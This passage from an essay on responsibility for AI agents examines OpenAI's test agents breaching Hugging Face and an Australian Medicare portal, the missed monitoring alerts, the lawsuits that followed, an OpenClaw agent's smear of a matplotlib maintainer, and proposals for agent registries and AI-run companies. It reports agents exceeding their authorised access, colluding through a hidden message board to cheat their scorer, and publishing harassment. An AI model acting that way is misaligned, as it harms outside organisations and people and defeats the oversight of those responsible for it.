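One defence of the receivers is that the deputy made a free choice. Carro and Lagnado cite the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who observed that people tend to see free and deliberate human actions as the real causes of what follows. If that is also the right moral view, a chooser who leaves the decision to a person deserves less punishment than one who leaves it to the roll of a die. But this defence applies to someone who delegates to an AI agent only if the agent's choice is free and deliberate in the same sense, which nobody has shown.

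The receivers also had only seven points of punishment to distribute, which may have encouraged them to treat responsibility as a fixed amount. But two people who steal a piano together can each be fully responsible for the theft. Likewise, blaming an agent for what it did is no reason to blame its user less.

How responsible a user is depends largely on what he knew and what precautions he could have taken. A participant who set the dial to "maximize profit" knew that the rolls were already fixed, so the program could earn him more only by misreporting them. He seems about as responsible as someone who typed in ten sixes himself. But if a user asked an agent to earn some money and had no reason to expect it to hack a bank, the hack may be a real example of the responsibility gap. After the first such incident becomes public, later users will find it harder to say that they had no reason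 to expect one.

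## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

Carro and Lagnado invented a story about an AI system that hacks computers nobody told it to attack. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents did much the same to real organisations. One opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. About 700 others took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built these agents and was running them in its own tests, so it was both developer and deployer and could not blame a careless customer. If outsiders can hold anyone accountable for what an agent does, it should be a company in that position.

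### Two timelines

The dates for the first incident come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the decision of 27 June. That decision appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's longer technical report.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not |
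| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to the attack |
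| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The complaint was public for five days before there was a suspect.

At least three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. One team noticed the message board in May and the on-call staff came across it in June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about it.

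The second timeline relies mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates are in Australian time.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending opens public and non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
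| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

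The known damage was small in both cases. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets related to the tests. On the Medicare portal, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

The delay angered Australian ministers most. OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the breach, having known about it for at least 29 days. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Albanese told reporters that this was "way too long". The government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to his office.

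### An investigation on the company's terms

In its account of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that staff had missed warnings, that the training of one model had reinforced some of the behaviour, and that its usual safeguards were not running during the tests. OpenAI's explanation was fuller than any Air Canada gave of its chatbot.

The same day, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that joined the attack seemed mainly to be looking for a way to cheat on their test by learning how the automated scorer worked.

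METR's investigation was partly independent. OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for experiments. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. In a footnote, the investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

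The larger limitation is that the outsiders' study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. The outsiders therefore examined what the agents did but not why people let the test continue after the June alert. The public knows about that decision only because OpenAI disclosed it.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access that the NTSB has. The comparison is apt, since the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash covered Uber's management as well as its operator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants deeper inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's repairs would work, which could take weeks or months.

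Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's handling of the Medicare breach to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, and apologised. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he was also asked why nobody had contacted a minister. He answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, which was "not good enough".

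Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. In Bovens's terms, the committee was a forum that could question an actor only because the actor had disclosed the breach. Nothing suggests that Kwon ran the test, chose to delay the email, or faced any penalty for either.

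### Who did the repairs

Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attackers' code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open Chinese model on its own machines. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for outside researchers to build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

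After OpenAI described the problem and offered a briefing, Services Australia's own staff confirmed the weakness, took the portal down and searched the logs.

OpenAI mostly made repairs to its own systems. It locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also paused one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing old records to find more incidents.

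OpenAI calculated that if its current monitoring had been running on the July tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. This gap in monitoring closely resembles the pottery shop's unused payment ceiling, and together these facts are strong evidence that OpenAI could have changed the outcome.

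The company also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

An incident on 20 September raises doubts about how well the new arrangements work. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested that claim, and it is unclear whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

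### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and no named employee

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety.

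According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The larger figure is a count of losses of control, not of successful attacks.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and to take away any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day on its review. A court could also count violations in ways that produce a much higher figure. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more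 to the company than the penalties.

The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later, so the state could still add individuals. By contrast, in a separate suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

Nobody at OpenAI is publicly known to have lost a job or faced a charge over either break-in. OpenAI's August account does not name the on-call staff who let the test continue. That seems fairer than what the pottery shop's director did to Colin, because it doesn't blame whoever was on duty. But the account doesn't name anyone more senior either, so the public cannot tell who decided to run the tests without the usual monitoring.

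### Misconfigured tests at other companies

OpenAI has responded to the lawsuit by saying that California singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI is right that others have had similar incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no breach of an Australian government website.

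How people describe the attack affects who seems to be at fault. Delangue called the attack on his company the first "autonomous agent cyberattack" and treated it as a problem for the whole field. Jacobs reports that some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test environment, which would make the attack one company's mistake.

"Misconfigured" is the more useful description for assigning responsibility, because it implies that someone made an error in the configuration and suggests what to fix. But it can also make a decision sound like a slip. Leaving the monitoring off a set of tests is a choice about how much risk to accept, and someone with authority over the tests either made that choice or failed to notice that there was one to make.

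Other laboratories' mistakes don't excuse OpenAI's or make its tests any safer. The industry-wide defence does have some force as a complaint about uneven enforcement. If three companies' agents broke into other people's computers, a state that sues only one of them should explain why. California might answer that OpenAI's incident was unusually large, or that enforcement has to start with one company.

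### Whether shared responsibility becomes too thin

A more general worry is based on the problem of many hands. If many people share responsibility for an outcome, each person's share is small, and it shrinks as more people are involved. A small share seems too little to justify a serious penalty, and it gives nobody much reason to take care.

Several parties contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unauthorised methods. The public test OpenAI was using mistakenly included tasks that were impossible to complete, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on such tasks. The on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face's own software had weaknesses. The agents also passed through an application on Modal, a cloud service. In a statement to Reuters quoted by Willison (2026), Modal's chief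 technology officer blamed the way a customer had set up that application.

Dividing responsibility can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose any one of five companies could prevent a $1 million loss by spending $300,000, and the law would make each pay a fifth of the damage. None of them would spend $300,000 to avoid paying $200,000, so the loss would happen.

The reply is that responsibility need not be divided. Five companies can each answer for the whole of a loss, just as the two piano thieves can. If each company faced its own $1 million fine, any of them would rather spend the $300,000 than rely on the others. Two companies might both spend it and waste some money, but that is much better than none of them spending it.

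Compensation works a little differently, because the victim should be paid only once. The law can let the victim collect the full amount from any one company, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, and leave that company to recover the others' shares. This protects the victim, but if the five companies eventually pay a fifth each, each has as little incentive to take care as before. A legislature that wants precautions as well as compensation therefore needs separate penalties.

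Blame and punishment still depend on what each party knew and could have done. Modal's customer may have been careless, but it would be unfair to fine it as heavily as the company whose agents carried out the attack. Even so, each party can owe a full explanation of its own part, and a victim may be entitled to full compensation from any of them.

The aftermath of the attack counts against the pessimistic view, at least for companies. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers within four days of Hugging Face's announcement and publicly accepted that the agents were responsible for the break-in. Bonta did not consider OpenAI's responsibility too small to sue over. The other parties' mistakes may reduce what OpenAI has to pay, but they have not stopped anyone from holding it to account.

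The view fits the inside of OpenAI better, where information was spread too thinly. The people who noticed the message board in May did not alert those who could have seen its importance in July, so several people each knew a little and perhaps nobody knew enough to see the danger. Making each of them answer for the whole attack would be harsh. It would be more sensible to give one person the duty to collect such warnings and the authority to stop a test, and then hold that person accountable for doing it. OpenAI's new rules on stopping and restarting tests go some way towards this, though the company has not said publicly who holds those powers.

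### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone there had a guilty mind. To send a person to prison, a prosecutor usually has to prove what that person intended or knew. Criminal law distinguishes several mental states, which would require different evidence in the Hugging Face case:

| Mental state | Meaning | What a prosecutor would need here |
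|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acting in order to bring about the result | Someone who told the agents to attack an outside company |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Someone who learned of the attack and let it continue |
| Recklessness | Seeing a serious, unjustified risk and going ahead anyway | Someone who realised the agents might break into other systems and left the test running |
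| Negligence | Failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Someone who should have realised this but did not |

Laws against hacking mostly require intent or knowledge. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Australia's Criminal Code, causing access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

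Delangue said he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. This would not settle the legal question, because someone can intend to enter a computer without wishing anyone harm. A more important obstacle for a prosecutor is that there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew at the time that they were doing it.

The best evidence of recklessness is the decision of 27 June. The staff on call knew agents were communicating in a way they should not have been. A prosecutor would also have to prove that at least one of these staff realised the agents might attack another organisation, not merely misbehave inside OpenAI's systems. The company says people did not yet understand what the message board meant. If true, this is a good defence to recklessness but not to negligence.

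OpenAI's two accounts of the warnings differ slightly on that point. Its technical report, as Axios quotes it, says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the public summary uses "should have". The summary's wording comes closer to admitting that someone fell short, rather than only that an earlier response was possible, though both accounts add that this is clear with hindsight. Bonta's claim in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is also the language of negligence, which would not be enough to convict anyone of hacking.

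The clearest acknowledgments that the activity might be wrong came from the agents. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued with it, while another called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. If a human hacker had written the first remark, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of what the hacker knew. But the law does not recognize a guilty mind in an AI, and the remark shows nothing about what a person knew unless that person had read it. Probably nobody had read it, because the monitoring was off.

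That gives companies an awkward incentive to read less of what their agents write, because prosecutors would then find it harder to prove what the company knew. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. But this rule would be hard to apply to a manager who left monitoring off because it was expensive or because nobody thought the test needed it.

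A prosecution over Medicare would be harder still. The breach came before the June alert, and the agent was doing ordinary research on medical spending. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the breach to someone climbing a low fence and added, "It wasn't asked to." Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police later told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but the police's answer does not establish that, because they apparently never examined the question.

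### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Australia may change what prosecutors have to prove. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company would commit the offence if it developed an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

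Under such a law, a prosecutor could ask what precautions the company had taken, without having to prove what anyone was thinking. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the main evidence would be that OpenAI had effective monitoring and did not use it on those tests. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable precautions, so it would not be punished for a freak accident.

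As described, the offence applies to companies. For it to apply to individuals as well, parliament would have to place a duty on a particular person, such as the executive who approves a test without monitoring. That executive would know about the duty in advance and be able to meet it, which was not true of Vasquez's responsibility for Uber's brakes. The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the planned safety rules, but the government has not said whether these would apply to individuals.

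Heavier penalties could also discourage companies from admitting to breaches that nobody else has noticed. Suppose a company thinks the government has a 5% chance of discovering a breach on its own. If the fine is $1 million whether or not the company reports the breach, reporting costs $1 million, while keeping quiet has an expected cost of $50,000. To make reporting cheaper, the fine for concealment would have to be more than $20 million, or 20 times the fine for a self-reported breach.

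The Australian plan would penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly and is expected to give some protection to those that do. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting, and said that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days in the Medicare case.

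## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free software library matplotlib, after he turned down its code. Somebody had set the agent up, given it a blog and told it to answer people without asking first, but that person has never told Shambaugh their name. Hugging Face, by contrast, found out whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI searched its own records and admitted the agents were its own.

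### A rejected contribution

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make it faster. According to Willison (2026), the change was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji often associated with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets anyone run an AI agent on their own machine, using any model they like.

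Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, partly to avoid overburdening its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to do it himself, so that a new programmer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worthwhile anyway.

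The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and told him to "judge the code, not the coder". It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog.

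The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working properly, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with and the site needed to repair its reputation. The agent had no reputation to protect, and Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible for it.

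### What the deployer admitted

Six days after the attack, the deployer came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The deployer switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work, which saved the deployer from reading its messages. When the agent mentioned a comment, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After people complained about the attack, the deployer told it to "act more professional".

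The deployer also released the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. Its only firm rule, which was worded more coarsely, was to be decent and keep private information private. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer claims not to know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

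Much of this depends on the word of someone nobody can identify:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the code, published the attack and later apologised | Public records on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and the agent's blog |
| Software did most of the work | Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in |
| Nobody ordered the attack or read it beforehand | The deployer's word |
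| SOUL.md contained what the deployer published | The deployer's word, and a nearly complete copy that the agent posted |

The agent's copy adds little, because the deployer controlled the agent. The activity record also can't rule out a single typed instruction during the first eight hours. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

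Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that vagueness about who was responsible lets people pass off deliberate cruelty as a software error. The reader is right about blame, because ordering a smear is much worse than failing to prevent one. The claim that the agent acted on its own makes the deployer look better, but nobody can test it while the deployer stays anonymous.

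A human is responsible under any of the three explanations. Even if the agent acted alone, the deployer had given it a way to publish and told it not to ask. But the deployer was never properly accountable, because no forum could demand an answer. They chose when to explain themselves and what to leave out, including why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the deployer as unknown.

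Shambaugh found clues to the person's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He could perhaps have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose the account's details. That would have taken time and money, and the details might have led only to a disposable email address.

### Authorized agency

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, starts from this case. He opposes legal personhood for AI because it would let people blame the bot, which he calls "responsibility laundering". His alternative, "authorized agency", has four parts and lets an agent act within limits that a named person has set.

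Schiavi calls the limits an "authority envelope". Permission to "use email" is too broad. The deployer should specify which kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purpose, and when it must stop and ask. MJ Rathbun's envelope might have allowed it to offer code to projects that accept AI contributions and to blog about its own work, but not to write about a named person without approval.

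This part had the best chance of the four of preventing the attack, if something stronger than SOUL.md enforced it. One of Shambaugh's readers pointed out that the agent's entire safety layer was in that file, which the agent could rewrite. It would have been safer to save each blog post as a draft until the deployer approved it. Reading a few blog posts takes only minutes, unlike approving 400 refunds.

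The "human of record" is a publicly named person who authorised the envelope and stays answerable even if the agent acts outside it. Schiavi draws on the idea from medicine that a doctor may still have something to answer for after a justified decision. With a human of record, Shambaugh could have demanded a correction on the first day. The deployer might also have reread the line about a programming god, knowing their own name would be attached to it.

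"Interrupt authority" is the owner's absolute right to pause or disable the agent without being penalised for it. This matters in a company, where an employee who stops a profitable agent may annoy her manager. It would have done little here because the deployer already had the power and did not use it. The deployer could have taken away the blog or shut down the virtual machine, although the agent claimed in a comment that a deployer can only add a note to the prompt, whereas a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh, or GitHub acting on his complaint, needed the power to stop the agent, and Schiavi's proposal gives it to neither.

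The last part is the "answerability chain", a traceable path from an agent's action to whoever authorised it. A human of record is of little use without this chain. Shambaugh needed both to limit the damage once the post was up. If the deployer's name had been in a register but nothing on the blog had pointed to the entry, he would have been no better off.

### Agents that lead back to nobody

MJ Rathbun had a deployer who could switch it off, even though outsiders could not tell who that was. Some agents may have nobody at the other end at all. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" when there is no meaningful or practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. She describes several ways this could happen, and a register would help with few of them:

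| How the agent becomes untethered | What a register could offer a victim |
|---|---|
| Someone sets it free on purpose | Probably nothing, since that person has no reason to register |
| Its creator dies or disappears | A name, but nobody to answer |
| Its creator is in a country such as North Korea | At best, the name of someone no court can reach |
| A shell company controls it | A company with no money |
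| It is the last in a long chain of agents that created other agents | The first agent's deployer, if every agent passed on the identifier |
| Someone has altered its model or merged it with another | Perhaps its deployer, but not which developer's work caused the fault |

Pearson notes that some platforms already offer agents that have no activity logs or off switch and that copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

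A register could deal with dead or absent creators by making registrations expire. If a living person had to renew an agent's credentials every three months, and the companies that supply its computing power cut it off when they lapsed, an abandoned agent would stop running within three months of its last renewal.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a chain of agents, even if everyone involved is honest and easy to find. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current rules assume one developer, one deployer and one user, but companies now combine agents from different providers. She wants legislators to require traceability before an accident forces courts to improvise. Suppose a travel company's agent hires a second firm's agent to compare hotels, and that agent hires a third to make a booking. If the third agent books the wrong week, the traveller needs a record of each handover to know whose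 mistake it was.

### Schemes for naming an agent's owner

*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that today's logs and login systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action online. Most schemes to change this are still plans.

The simplest existing form of identification is the user-agent header, a line of text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its agent had broken the rules on these headers while collecting data from Amazon's systems, according to the National Law Review. Amazon knew which company to sue, but a header is little help against a deployer who wants to hide, because a program's maker can put anything in it.

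A digital signature is harder to fake. In *LLMs and Agents usage in the CCG*, a discussion on a web standards mailing list, Hommrich (2026) describes an identifier called did:trail. The organisation that deploys an agent registers it and signs for it, which lets others trace the agent to a known human. Someone on the list asked how to enforce this for every item an agent produces. Enforcement is the difficulty in Shambaugh's case, because an unsigned blog post looks like any other.

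Platforms themselves could require identification. Axios reports that Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wants to offer agents a central identity, much as people use a Facebook account to log in elsewhere. This identity could show that two posts came from the same agent, but it would reveal the deployer only if Moltbook checked who was behind the account. Humans also pose as bots on Moltbook, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate that they accounted for 54% of its activity.

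In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026. According to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* (2026), the bill would let users of platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers choose an agent from a vetted provider. Providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users revoke its permissions. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees the bill as an attempt to promote independent agents that help people resist the power of large platforms. It is therefore aimed at companies that supply agents to consumers, and would not clearly cover someone who runs OpenClaw at home.

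### What registration would cost

The most direct drawback is the loss of anonymity. Many people have good reasons to hide their names online, such as an employee exposing wrongdoing or a dissident who uses an agent to publish banned news. Schiavi's human of record is publicly named, which would identify both. A confidential register that gave each agent a public number and released the owner's name only when a court ordered it would be less harmful, but a hacker or a hostile government might still get hold of the list.

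Shambaugh's search for the agent's operator suggests a partial alternative. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the agent without revealing who they were. A platform could use the same method to make sure that someone receives complaints, but a victim who wanted compensation would still need the operator's name.

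Registers also tend to miss the people who cause the most trouble. Pearson concedes that if agents can choose when to show a credential, it would mainly catch those that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". She cites a proposal by Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research institute, to treat unregistered agents like ships without a flag, so that any law-abiding company may refuse to serve them. The companies that sell computing power are the obvious place to start. Refusing service might have worked against MJ Rathbun's deployer, who relied on models from several providers. It would fail against someone who runs an open model on their own computer, and AI Frontiers warns that agents with no human behind them might seek out poorly monitored machines.

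Other deployers would register under somebody else's name. Pearson expects that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, and that the person might have little money for a victim to claim. That person would be a meat shield with no control over the agent. Suppose a man with $2,000 in savings lends his name to 200 agents at $50 a year each, earning $10,000 a year. If one of the agents does $100,000 of damage, he loses his $2,000 and the victim cannot recover the rest.

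Compulsory insurance would help the victim, and insurers would want to know why one man was answering for 200 agents. Schiavi insists on a person "whose authority is real", so an inspector could also test whether a registered owner is genuine by asking them to pause the agent within an hour. A front man who had to ask somebody else to do it would fail the test.

### Cars and dogs

Car registration shows how such a system can work without publishing anyone's name. The victim of an accident needs only the number plate, and the authorities can match it to the registered keeper. Most countries also require insurance, since few drivers could pay for a serious crash themselves.

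The comparison fails because people can see that a car has no plates, whereas an agent without an identifier can pass for a person. This one was easier to recognise only because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. To exclude unregistered agents, a website would therefore have to make its human visitors prove that they were human, so people who have never used an agent would lose anonymity too. A car can also be in only one place at a time, but someone can copy an agent a thousand times in an afternoon. Insurers set a driver's premium partly from past accidents, but Pearson points out that an agent able to shed its identity could also shed its record.

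Dog ownership is a closer analogy in another respect, because a dog acts on its own but can't be sued. In many American states, the owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Elsewhere, the victim may have to show that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Under the second rule, MJ Rathbun's deployer could have argued that the agent had never attacked anybody before. The first rule is fairer to someone in Shambaugh's position, who had no say in whether the agent ran or what its instructions said.

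But a dog's owner usually has a good idea of what dogs do, and the harm a dog can cause is limited to the people near it. An agent's deployer knows much less about its behaviour, most of which comes from a model that another company trained. Strict liability for the deployer alone would leave that company with too little responsibility. A dog warden can also catch a stray, whereas nobody can round up an abandoned agent in the same way, particularly if copies of it are running on private machines in several countries.

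## Argentina's plan for companies without humans

People harmed by an abandoned agent may have nobody to sue. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argues that they would be better protected if AI operated through companies, because a company has assets that a court can seize. On 29 May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Among many other changes, the bill would recognise companies that AI runs from day to day.

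A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are already legal persons, and their owners usually have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) explains that the bill would not make the AI itself a legal person. The company would still own the property and owe the debts, while software did the work.

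### What the bill requires of humans

Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, creates the "automated company", a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, such a company must include the word "Automated" in its name. In El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*, the lawyer Christian Fox notes that a company must give the public this warning only if autonomous agents do 100% of the work, so keeping one employee with a small but real job might be enough to avoid the duty.

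An automated company still needs owners, who Infobae says must be people or other legal persons. Argentina's inspector general of companies told Congress that the bill covers only companies that identify their shareholders or ultimate beneficiaries. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional, which seems true only in the sense that one company can own another. A company needs only one shareholder, and Marval notes that this shareholder may itself be a single-shareholder company. There could therefore be several companies between the human owner and the agent.

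It is less clear whether the company needs a human director. *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, published by iProfesional, reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill's original text would allow AI agents to fill the entire board. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web, the bill has a "human floor" because a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does. Both readings could be correct, but there would be no such floor if every director were an AI agent, because no human director would be answerable for the configuration.

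Article 14 makes the company liable with its own assets for harm to outsiders. This wording leaves open whether a victim must first prove that somebody was careless.

The bill also creates a form of decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a company whose rules for making decisions and sharing profits run partly or wholly as computer code. Although this form is more autonomous, its human duties are clearer. The Next Web lists a human legal representative, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered.

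Milei made his public case for the plan on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a communiqué from the Oficina del Presidente. It discusses the company's assets and the penalties it would face, but not any human representative, promoter or supervising director. The government has promoted the plan as a way to create non-human corporations, but the bill is more cautious.

### A rival bill with a named human

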